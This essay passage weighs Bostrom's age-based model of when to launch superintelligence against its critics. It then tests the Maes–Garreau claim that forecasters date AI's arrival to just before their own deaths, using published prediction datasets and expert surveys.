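Suppose life after a successful launch is worth so much that a person can ignore the years before it. She then wants the best possible chance of being alive at the launch and surviving it. Waiting another year raises that chance by the amount the launch risk falls that year, but lowers it by *m*₀ × (1 − risk), the chance that she dies during the year and misses a launch that would have gone well. Waiting is better for her as long as the first amount is larger than the second.

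Take a launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone:

- An 80-year-old has a yearly risk of death of about 6%, which is an assumption of this example. Waiting costs her 0.06 × 0.8, or 4.8 percentage points a year.
- A 20-year-old has a yearly risk of about 0.07%. Waiting costs him 0.0007 × 0.8, or 0.056 percentage points a year.

If safety work lowers the risk of the launch from 20% to 19% in the first year, the 80-year-old should want the launch today and the 20-year-old should want to wait. If the risk keeps falling by a twentieth each year, the 20-year-old should want to wait about 25 years, by which time the 80-year-old would almost certainly be dead. The 20-year-old would then be 45, his yearly risk of death would have risen to about 0.3%, and the risk of the launch would have fallen to between 5% and 6%.

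An old person should not always want haste, though. If the risk from launching were 95% and fell by a twentieth a year, the 80-year-old would gain nearly five percentage points and lose 0.3 by waiting the first year. At that rate of progress, she should want an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 54%. Ignoring the years before the launch changes the result little. With Bostrom's average chance of dying of 2.5% a year, people should launch immediately at risks up to 33% by this simpler calculation, and up to 32% by his full formula.

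The example leaves out people's love for their families. An 80-year-old may care more about her grandson's chances than about her own. Bostrom accepts this but thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents.

Bostrom also argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier still, because people close to death are badly off and cannot wait for better odds. The reverse would follow if a life were more or less complete at 70, because the old would then have little to gain and the young a great deal to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea, suspecting that long life seems unappealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.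 This is good evidence that very old people value their time, though it concerns months of life rather than centuries.

### Consent and other objections

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for speed abhorrent. At 58, he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient chooses surgery for himself, but whoever launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population rather than everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

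Supporters of speed can answer that a ban also imposes a decision on others, including cancer patients whom superintelligence might have saved. They have a point, but the two cases are not equal, because most people think it worse to kill a stranger than to delay the discovery of his cure. Someone who launches superintelligence at a 20% risk is gambling with the lives of people who could have gone on living, and the comparison with surgery makes that gamble look more ordinary than it is.

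Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He says ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the model assumes people are only mildly cautious, which gives his guess some support. Plenty of people with 40 years left would surely refuse an even chance of immediate death, whatever they stood to gain. The estimates Bostrom uses come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of 1,400 years.

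Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, because they may misjudge the facts or say what sounds respectable. He is right, but this is a weak reason to risk their lives. Häggström calls it paternalism to override people's wishes for that reason.

Many people also want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and the model gives that wish no weight. Critics point out that, in terms of average lifespan, a 32% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 32% of people. Yet in the second case the survivors can have children and carry on. The critics argue that if it is monstrous to kill a third of humanity so that the rest may live longer, the gamble should be at least as unacceptable.

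Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that allowing a technology to go ahead may differ morally from killing people by lottery. This reply addresses the lottery but not extinction. He has also said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated morality implies, as his earlier papers had done for the impersonal part.

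Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Someone who cares mainly about living people could still find that worthwhile.

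In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude or torment, the acceptable risk would be lower, and nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

Häggström's last complaint is about how people will use the paper. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always reply that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. He particularly worries about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he thinks is already strongly motivated to press ahead.

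Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and his subtitle includes the words "existing people". His advice to slow down at the end is also less reckless than Häggström's title implies. But he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and only a couple of ways a campaign could do good. He then offers a slogan for readers who want a practical upshot. A busy official is more likely to remember the slogan than the restriction to existing people, so the fear of misuse is reasonable, though it is not evidence that the calculation is wrong.

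### The same hope and the opposite conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted the singularity to come in time for his grandparents. He now wants governments to ban superintelligence because his view of the danger changed, though he kept the hope of escaping death.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls growing up with the view that technology's supporters were the good side and its critics the bad side. He believed that individual lives were at stake, but not the future itself. In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, he realized that the technology could wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He concluded that his attachment to its expected benefits must have kept him from seeing something so obvious.

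The discovery did not change his plans. He still wanted to go "full steam ahead on AI", but now he wanted to build it before anyone built dangerous nanotechnology. Looking back, he thought he had just found another reason for what he already believed.

The real break came some years later, when Yudkowsky realised how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his decision to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to do it. Other researchers told him that if he delayed, someone else would win the prize. He answered that they would not understand the problem until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure. In his view, the difficulty is set by nature, and no deadline reduces it. An approaching death is also a deadline, so the advice applies equally to people who want AI in time to save themselves.

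In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs. Two years later he and his colleague Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on developing advanced AI. They do not want the ban to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, and that they still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". They reject the choice between now and never, and think people should take the time to do the job properly.

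For people who would die during the delay, some of its advocates recommend ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools to speed it up, and brain preservation by cryonics or chemical fixation. They expect that any AI able to offer immortality could also restore someone from a well-preserved brain. They consider it villainous to risk everyone's life for a chance at one's own immortality, and they advise people willing to do so to sign up for preservation too, because it offers better odds.

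Whether brain preservation gives a dying man better odds than launching superintelligence today depends on how dangerous the launch is. If superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, he has a 5% chance of surviving a launch, so preservation is better if it gives him more than a 5% chance of waking up. If the risk is 20%, preservation would have to give him more than an 80% chance, and nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

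If the 80-year-old in the earlier example thought preservation would work, she could likewise subtract her chance of revival from what she would lose by waiting. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by one percentage point in a year, she would have to be almost 80% sure of the method before waiting became the better choice. Bostrom has said that there is a fair chance that current techniques preserve enough, but that hardly anyone uses them. He agrees that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later.

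Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. This is a useful check on arguments for hurrying for the sake of the dying. Some of them would say yes and others no, and neither side can claim to speak for them without asking.

Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about facts rather than values. If the starting risk is 99%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and it falls by 5% a year, his formula gives a best wait of about 22 years. If the risk stayed at 99%, the best choice under his model would be never to launch. Bostrom reaches short delays mostly because he considers lower risks, or faster progress in reducing them.

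They would still disagree about when to stop waiting. In that example, the 22-year wait ends with a launch that has a 32% chance of killing everyone, a risk Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject. The remaining disagreement is about how much humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of people alive today.

### Wanting an early date and predicting one

None of these calculations is a forecast. Bostrom's *t* is the best time to launch for people with certain interests, not a prediction of when launching will be possible. He tries values of 0, 5, 10 and 20 for the number of years until human-level AI exists, without arguing for any of them.

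The date when someone wants superintelligence can be far from the date when they expect it. An 80-year-old who fully agreed with Bostrom's paper might want it tomorrow and expect it in 2080. Häggström fears it will come much earlier than he wants. Kurzweil both hopes for and predicts an early date, with human-level AI in 2029, but his wish to live is not a premise of his argument. Critics who accuse him of motivated reasoning have to show separately that this wish affected his estimate.

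Yudkowsky's account of his own mistake is sometimes relevant to that charge but does not settle it. He concluded that attachment to the benefits had made him overlook a danger, not that it had made him misjudge the date. A person can be badly biased about whether superintelligence will be safe and still be right about when it will arrive.

People who want advanced AI to arrive early can also help make that happen, as Yudkowsky intended with his target years. If someone who founds an AI company or funds research correctly forecasts an early date, that might reflect good judgement or the work that he and others did to make it happen.

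## The criticism that the dates are wishful

Critics have long suspected that singularitarians choose their dates, perhaps unconsciously, so that the technology arrives while they are alive to use it. The best-known evidence comes from Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab. In 1993 she gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria.

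### Maes's talk

Maes had noticed that some of her colleagues were seriously interested in moving their minds into computers. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that this would become possible, and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had supervised her postdoctoral research, attended the conference and described the result in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Brooks says the years matched for every one of them, so that each man expected uploading "just in the nick of time".

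A match like that would be hard to explain without wishful thinking. If Maes's colleagues had judged only the technology, a man born in 1940 and a man born in 1955 who read the same journals should have given about the same date. On Brooks's account, the older man would have said 2010 and the younger 2025.

Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, according to *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Her piece in the festival catalogue, which Ars Electronica keeps online, has a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures". We therefore don't know how many people she included, how closely the years matched, or how she treated people who gave a range. Even if the suspicion is right, one would not expect a perfect match in every case. The pattern is worth looking for, but one colleague's memory of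 a talk is poor evidence that it exists.

If Brooks remembered correctly, many of the predictions have already failed. Anyone on the chart who was 37 or older in 1993 would have turned seventy by the end of 2026, and nobody can upload a mind.

All the colleagues who were counting on uploading were men. Maes suggested that women might want it less because pregnancy and birth already give them a physical experience of renewing themselves. She may be right, but the small number of women in the field in 1993 would explain the pattern just as well.

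### Kelly's law

The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting on the singularity for his book *Radical Evolution*, and thought it extended to other technologies. He suggested that when people begin to imagine something that seems achievable, they tend to place it within their own lifespan. Kelly combined the two observations into the law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the "Maes–Garreau point". He defined this point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime, one year before the end of their life expectancy.

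With a researcher's help, Kelly then collected every prediction of the singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birthdates. In half the cases, the singularity was due before the predictor's death, assuming everyone lived to 100. That is less than the "most" in Kelly's law, and with ordinary lifespans the share could only have been the same or smaller. Kelly found the pattern mainly in predictions from the previous fifty years. He also admitted that he had not examined many predictions about other technologies, although the law covers all of them.

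Kelly's chart also differs from Maes's in that she plotted dates for uploading and he plotted dates for the singularity. He could treat the two as nearly the same because, as he tells it, her colleagues assumed that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately. This assumption makes *b* almost zero in the inequality *H* + *a* + *b* < *D*. If *b* is really twenty or forty years, many of the people whom Kelly counted as expecting to be saved would die before uploading became available.

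Kelly also pointed out that forecasters expected several major developments by about 2040, including the singularity, a desktop computer as powerful as a brain, a Chinese economy larger than America's, and a peak in world population. He was not surprised that baby boomers would be dying at about the same time. His arithmetic is loose, since someone born in 1950 who expects to live to 80 has a Maes–Garreau point of 2029, and 2040 fits someone born in 1961. The list also weakens the claim that a wish for immortality explains the dates, because a peak in world population would not save anyone from death.

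Kelly himself offered a milder explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths and so forecast a nearer future. That habit would lead them to place feared events within their lifetimes as well as hoped-for ones, so even if the law were true, it would not establish that forecasters believe what they want to believe. Kelly also wrote that he shared the hope.

### A strong version and a weak one

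People who cite the law often confuse the strong claim that predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's expected death with the weak claim that they fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime. Brooks described the strong claim, while Kelly's chart and the wording of his law concern the weak one.

Let *P* be the predicted year, *B* the predictor's year of birth and *L* the lifespan he or she expects. The strong version is then

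*P* ≈ *B* + *L*,

with *P* slightly the smaller, and the weak version is only

*P* < *B* + *L*.

If the strong version holds, a 30-year-old in 2007 who expects to live to 80 should predict a date shortly before 2057, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation should predict one shortly before 2027. Each extra year of age would make the predicted date a year earlier. Technical evidence gives no reason for this pattern, so a clear finding of it would be damaging.

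The weak version is much easier to satisfy. Suppose everyone in 2007 had predicted 2040 for excellent technical reasons. With a lifespan of 80, everyone under 47 would conform to it, and with Kelly's lifespan of 100, everyone under 67 would. The share who conform would then depend on the forecasters' ages, not on their hopes. Kelly's result is rather reassuring, because half of the predictors put the singularity later than their own hundredth birthdays, which would be odd if they were choosing dates that could save them.

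Individual predictions fit the two versions differently. Ray Kurzweil would be about 91 at his date for uploading, so his prediction fits the weak version if he lives that long, but the date comes about two decades after Maes's age of seventy. Eliezer Yudkowsky would have been between 26 and 31 in his early target years, far from the end of a normal lifespan. Later researchers tested both versions on larger collections of forecasts.

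Critics have a case even without the strong version of their claim. When evidence is thin, a forecaster has to choose among many defensible assumptions, and one who badly wants to live may stop looking once he gets a date he can reach. This bias would not produce a neat line on a chart. It is reasonable to worry that it affected Kurzweil, but of the two thresholds he considered for the singularity, he chose the one that his trends reach in the mid-2040s rather than the early 2030s. Wishful thinking about his own survival would have favored the earlier date.

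### The rapture of the nerds

Some critics go further and regard the whole expectation as a religion in disguise. Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Paul seems to have expected to be alive for it when he wrote the letter on which the doctrine mainly rests. Singularitarians also expect that people will soon be able to escape death, and hope to be among them. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), and concluded that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the yearning understandable but worried that it drew attention away from poverty, nuclear weapons and climate change. By 2009, according to Scientific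 American, he was writing of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

Horgan's 2008 article was part of a special report on the singularity in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional body for electrical engineers. In the report's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette tied the religious charge to the dates. He argued that a person obsessed with his own death takes no comfort in a conscious computer 400 years from now and wants one within 25. He complained that believers predicted fabulous advances in a period "so conveniently short" that they could hope to live forever. This describes the temptation fairly, but Zorpette's stated reason for rejecting Kurzweil's conclusion was that "we all know it's wrong", and he left most of the detailed argument to his contributors.

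Those contributors were less hostile than the title suggests. Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were all confident that machines would one day be conscious. They were more doubtful about uploading, especially in time for anyone then alive. Brooks, who had made Maes's talk famous, therefore shared much of the singularitarians' view of machines.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has worked out the comparison in most detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found counterparts among popular writers on AI, who resent bodies that learn slowly and die, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to live in it as minds that can be copied without limit. Geraci (2010), in *The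 Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that Kurzweil and Hans Moravec expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them so accurately that the replica is as good as the original. In their books, technological evolution takes the place of God's plan and makes the outcome just as certain.

Geraci mainly tries to explain where these beliefs come from and why they spread. He thinks Western readers accept them easily because apocalyptic ideas already pervade their culture. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. The contrast supports his explanation only weakly, since Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. He also defines religion very broadly, as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman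 and the subhuman. Under that definition, many people would be practicing religion merely by arguing about robots or apes.

In 2010 Geraci did not argue that the predictions were false, and said they mattered "whether or not they are plausible". Eight years later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, he pointed out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asked why anyone should believe the latest. The comparison suggested to him that people who predict a transformed world are unlikely to live to see it. But he granted that technologists can measure progress, which gives them better evidence than religious prophets had. His remaining objection, which does not depend on the comparison with religion, was that a trend line leaves out surprises and economic limits.

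### What the resemblance proves

The philosopher John Messerly (2016) replied to Horgan in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* that people can want something to be true and turn out to be right. This is correct, but the origin of a belief still affects how far to trust the person who holds it. Suppose a man wants to live forever so badly that he would predict uploading in his lifetime whatever the evidence. His prediction then carries no information, so a listener who had put the chance at 10% should leave it there rather than lower it to 1%. If he also produces a chart of computing prices, she can check the chart for herself.

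Messerly also argued that Horgan had lumped together religious and technological immortality. In his view, religious belief in immortality rests only on yearning, whereas technological immortality rests on scientific possibilities. This distinction helps answer the charge of pseudoscience, but it does little to support the predicted dates, because a technology that is possible could still be 300 years away, too late for someone who is 60 today.

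Comparing AI with the Rapture rather than with other technologies is also a choice. Yudkowsky, commenting in 2008 under a sceptical essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, compared it with heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy. He wrote that each looked fifty years away or impossible a hundred years before it arrived, and still did five years before. The success rate therefore depends on the comparison, and is zero for failed apocalypses and 100% for aeroplanes and reactors. Yudkowsky chose technologies that succeeded, but he could have chosen commercial fusion power, which has seemed a few decades away for most of a century. He concluded only that people have very little information about when AI will come, which counts against confident early dates as much as confident late ones.

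Hopes that resemble religious ones have sometimes come true by ordinary means. For centuries people in India prayed to the goddess Shitala for protection from smallpox, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Alchemists never found the elixir of life they wanted. Both outcomes depended on whether anyone had a method that worked, so asking how religious the hope looked would not have helped predict them. The comparison with religion would be more damaging if believers accepted no failure as evidence against them. Kurzweil, at least, makes dated predictions that can be proved wrong, and several have been.

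Aaronson, a sceptic, conceded in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that emotion and experience coloured his own outlook as much as Kurzweil's. He said he would press a button to abolish death after about five seconds' hesitation. He also agreed that the "Rapture of the Nerds" was compatible with the known laws of physics, but he did not think it was near.

### How the sceptics' own forecasts have fared

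Aaronson said that if he were "forced at gunpoint" to guess, he would say human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. According to Geraci, nearly all the contributors to the IEEE Spectrum report thought a computer would take at least centuries to equal the brain. AI's recent results in mathematics make these estimates look far too long, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 look much more reasonable, whatever his motives for choosing it.

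The novelist Charles Stross had a different reason for doubt. Readers of his singularity novel *Accelerando* kept taking him for a believer, so in 2011 he wrote an essay, reproduced on CodeProject, to tell them that "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He argued that human intelligence evolved to help a particular kind of body survive, and that human-equivalent AI was unlikely because nobody would pay for a machine that was lazy, emotionally unstable or had plans of its own. He expected increasingly attentive machines and no AI-driven take-off, fast or slow. A reader called Simon replied that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such an AI tomorrow if they could.

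Ramez Naam, another science-fiction writer, made a similar case even though he taught at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he wrote that very little work on strong AI was under way because companies had no incentive to do it. Customers, he reasoned, would not want a car with its own opinions about where to go. He and Stross were right that customers would prefer obedient machines, but wrong to expect this to keep companies away from general AI. Developers found that they could sell systems with very broad abilities without first settling whether those systems were conscious, and the largest technology companies now compete to build them.

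Naam's mathematical argument against a runaway take-off has lasted better. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as capable as itself, an improvement of about 41%. The next improvement would be about 19%, and the one after that 9%. Multiplied together, all the later steps come to

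2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2,

so the whole process only doubles the first AI's intelligence. The calculation assumes that each AI has no more time or hardware than the one before, and nobody knows whether the difficulty really rises with the square. It is still a better reason for doubt than any likeness to the Book of Revelation.

In the IEEE Spectrum report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) disputed the trend lines in *Singular Simplicity*, denying that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less change. This may be true of daily life, but AI could speed up without every other technology doing so.

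Nordmann's example of a bad extrapolation is more useful. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from their brains, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, and that overcoming this obstacle would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. He was right to doubt the 2020 date. But in 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The obstacle was overcome sooner than his essay suggested.

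Nordmann also suggested a source of inflated forecasts unrelated to fear of death. Researchers who collaborate across fields cannot check one another's claims and badly want their partners' contributions to work, so they accept promises they would reject from someone in their own discipline. If he is right, a forecaster could be far too optimistic about uploading without wanting to be uploaded.

Progress in AI has hardly affected the sceptics' separate arguments about uploading. Horgan (2008), in *The consciousness conundrum*, relied on specialists who thought singularity enthusiasts underrated the brain's complexity. One of them, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, stressed that every brain is unique and constantly changes in response to experience. Anyone who wants to upload a particular person has to deal with this, whereas AI developers could ignore it because they never tried to copy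 a brain.

Stross thought uploading was not obviously impossible. He suspected that the hardest part would be the body and its surroundings rather than the mind, and he expected fierce resistance from people whose faith promises an afterlife. He was 46 when he wrote the essay, young enough to have a good chance of reaching 2045, so he had much the same interest in an early date as the people he was criticising. But he concluded that it would be unwise to live as if uploading would come in his lifetime.

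## Whether predicted dates follow predictors' lifespans

The Maes–Garreau law fits some famous predictions but not others. Good turned 84 in 2000, the year by which he had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not. Vinge turned 79 in 2023, at the end of his thirty-year forecast, and Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029, his date for advanced AI. If each man expected to live to 80, all three predicted advanced AI within five years of his own death. But Moravec would be 92 at his date for a robot with human intellect, and Yudkowsky's target years fell long before his old age. Leaving those two out would make every example fit, so a fair test has to use predictions that nobody chose to illustrate the law.

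### Predicted dates and expected deaths

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Many gave no date, and some held that AI was impossible. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the 95 dated predictions to test whether people predict that AI will arrive just before they die.

Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave even odds, or the median answer in an expert survey. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or more powerful kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, so the collection mixes predictions of human-level AI with predictions of superintelligence. These rules can determine whether a prediction fits the law. For example, the midpoint of Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 falls in 2017, seven years before his eightieth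 birthday, whereas his "within thirty years" falls only one year before it.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Twelve of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. According to Brooks, every date on Maes's lost chart had matched. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the Maes-Garreau law was false for their data.

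They did not calculate how many predictions would by chance fall within five years of the predictor's expected death, and without that baseline 22% (12 of 55) is hard to interpret. As an illustration, suppose the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it. Of the 61 possible gaps in whole years, 11 are within five years of death, so chance alone would put 18% of the predictions there, or about 10 of 55. The actual 12 is close enough to 10 that chance could easily explain the difference.

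The result also limits how many forecasters could be following the law undetected. If about one forecaster in twenty set the date by their own death and the rest spread theirs evenly, one would expect 22%. Because the sample is small, the true share of forecasters following the law could be as high as one in five. The data therefore rule out a law that applies to nearly everyone, but they don't rule out a minority who behave as Brooks described.

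### Sotala's earlier counts

Before the paper came out, Sotala tested the weak version of the law, that predicted dates fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI before the predictor's death and 34 put it later. Because some people had made several predictions, he also counted only each person's earliest, and 19 of those 46 fell within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly wrote "most", but neither count is a majority.

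Sotala also calculated the gap between each predicted date and the predictor's death, and found that it was within five years for 6 of 37 predictions, or 16%. The sample shrank from 46 to 37, probably because he needed the predictor's age to calculate a gap but could count a very distant date as too late without it. The paper's 55 is probably the same kind of subset of the 65, with repeat predictions left in. If so, the 22% includes a few frequent forecasters more than once, and the 16% is the fairer figure.

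He published most of the individual gaps, in order of size, so anyone can recount them with a different lifespan. The choice of lifespan matters because Maes used 70 years while Kelly assumed 100.

| Assumed age at death | Predictions of AI by that age | Predictions within five years of that age |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 of 37 | 8 of 37 |
| 80 | 18 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| 90 | 23 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| 100 | 27 of 37 | 3 of 37 |

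The counts are approximate, since Sotala assumed that the few predictors already past 80 would live no longer. The middle column shows that whether the weak version of the law holds depends little on what forecasters believe about AI. The same predictions break it if people die at 70 and satisfy it comfortably if they live to 100. A forecaster who expects medicine to keep him alive to 100 might count himself among those who will be saved, while a critic using ordinary life tables would not. The strong version does badly at every assumed lifespan. Even at Maes's 70, where it does best, 29 of the 37 predictions miss.

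Wishful forecasters might also prefer dates shortly before their deaths to dates shortly after, since a technology that arrives after they die would be too late to save them. Assuming death at 80, nine of Sotala's 37 predictions fall in the last ten years of the predictor's life or in the year of death, and five fall in the ten years afterwards. The difference is in the direction critics expect, but if predictions were equally likely to fall in either period, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about one time in five.

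The baseline of 18% may also be too high. In Sotala's sample, 12 of the 37 predictions lay more than 30 years from the predictor's death. If about the same share of the 55 did, chance would put only about seven of them close to death, and the actual 12 would look like a mild excess. A researcher could get a better baseline by randomly pairing each predictor's age with the waiting time another predictor gave, counting how many of the resulting dates fall close to the predictor's death, and repeating this thousands of times. If the real pairs produced such dates much more often than the shuffled ones, the waiting times would have to depend partly on the predictors' ages.

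### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival joke about AI, that it is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts, together 36% of the total. An even spread over the next fifty years would have put 20% in a ten-year band. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

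They described the experts' preference for this band as weak evidence, and mentioned a common explanation for it. According to this explanation, a researcher who predicts "twenty years" makes his work seem important enough to fund, but will have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. This fits a 45-year-old who plans to retire at 65, but it fits a 30-year-old poorly, because he would still have fifteen years of his career left when the date arrived. He may say "twenty years" because it sounds like a reasonable time for a hard problem.

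The habit does not depend on when predictors expect to die. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who both say "twenty years" in 2026 both predict 2046, when one would be 50 and the other 90. But middle-aged people's predictions can still fit the Maes–Garreau law as a result of the habit. A 50-year-old who says "twenty-five years" expects AI at 75, within an ordinary lifespan, even if he hasn't considered his own death. The habit would explain why Armstrong found in the early data that people of about fifty were perhaps slightly more likely than others to expect AI just within their lifetimes.

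### Age and the expected wait

A second kind of test checks whether older people expect AI sooner, without using individual dates of death. Under the strong version of the law, people who expect to live to 80 should predict a wait of about 50 years at age 30 and about 10 years at age 70. A graph of waiting time against age would then show a line that falls by one year for every year of age. If forecasters ignored their own deaths, the line would be flat.

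AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI, using a later version of the data that Armstrong and Sotala used. A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling line, and 0 would mean that there was no straight-line relation. The correlation is negative, as critics predict, but very close to 0.

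Even if everyone followed the law, the correlation would be weaker than −1, because forecasts also differ for other reasons. The correlation equals the slope of the line multiplied by the spread of the ages and divided by the spread of the waiting times. If, for illustration, the ages had a standard deviation of 12 years and the waiting times one of 30, the strong version of the law, with a slope of −1, would give a correlation of −0.4. The observed correlation of −0.017 would correspond to a slope of about −0.04. At that slope, a 70-year-old would expect AI less than two years sooner than a 30-year-old, compared with forty years sooner under the strong version.

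With only about 55 predictions, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.28 and 0.25. On the same assumptions about spread, that range comfortably excludes a slope of −1 but not a slope of −0.5, which is roughly what one would see if half the forecasters followed the law and half ignored it. The correlation is therefore good evidence against the law as Brooks told it, but only moderate evidence against a weaker tendency.

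AI Impacts allowed that something else might be hiding the effect. The date of the prediction is an obvious candidate, because the collection covers six decades. If young researchers in the optimistic 1960s expected AI soon, and older ones after the disappointments of the 1980s expected a long wait, this difference would tilt the line upwards and could cancel a real downward slope. Surveying everyone in the same month avoids this problem.

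### Seniority among AI researchers

The largest such survey went to researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report writing to more than 18,000 working addresses in October 2023 and receiving 2,778 responses (15%). Their invitation was vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part, so the sample should contain fewer people who want to promote a view of the future than a collection of published predictions does.

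Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of these researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a somewhat stricter standard than human-level AI. Half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% in 2047.

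Neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on these forecasts. If the strong version held, someone with thirty more years in the field, and therefore roughly thirty years older, should have named a date about thirty years earlier. The survey could detect much smaller differences. For example, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years sooner than everyone else.

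The wording of the question affected answers more than seniority did. Researchers asked to give years for fixed probabilities put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. Answers this sensitive to wording could easily be swayed by wishful thinking, which makes it more telling that senior researchers did not give earlier dates.

However, time in the field is an imperfect stand-in for age. Someone who moved into AI from physics at 50 counts as a beginner. The typical respondent had spent only five years in their main area of AI, so the survey probably reached few people near the end of their lives. It could have missed a strong effect confined to researchers over 65. A plot of data from the previous wave, in 2022, showed that researchers with more time in the field expected a slightly longer wait, the opposite of what the law predicts.

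No newer wave of this survey seems to have appeared. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presents the survey's publication in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research as news, but the answers date from October 2023. Many of the same people would presumably give an earlier date today.

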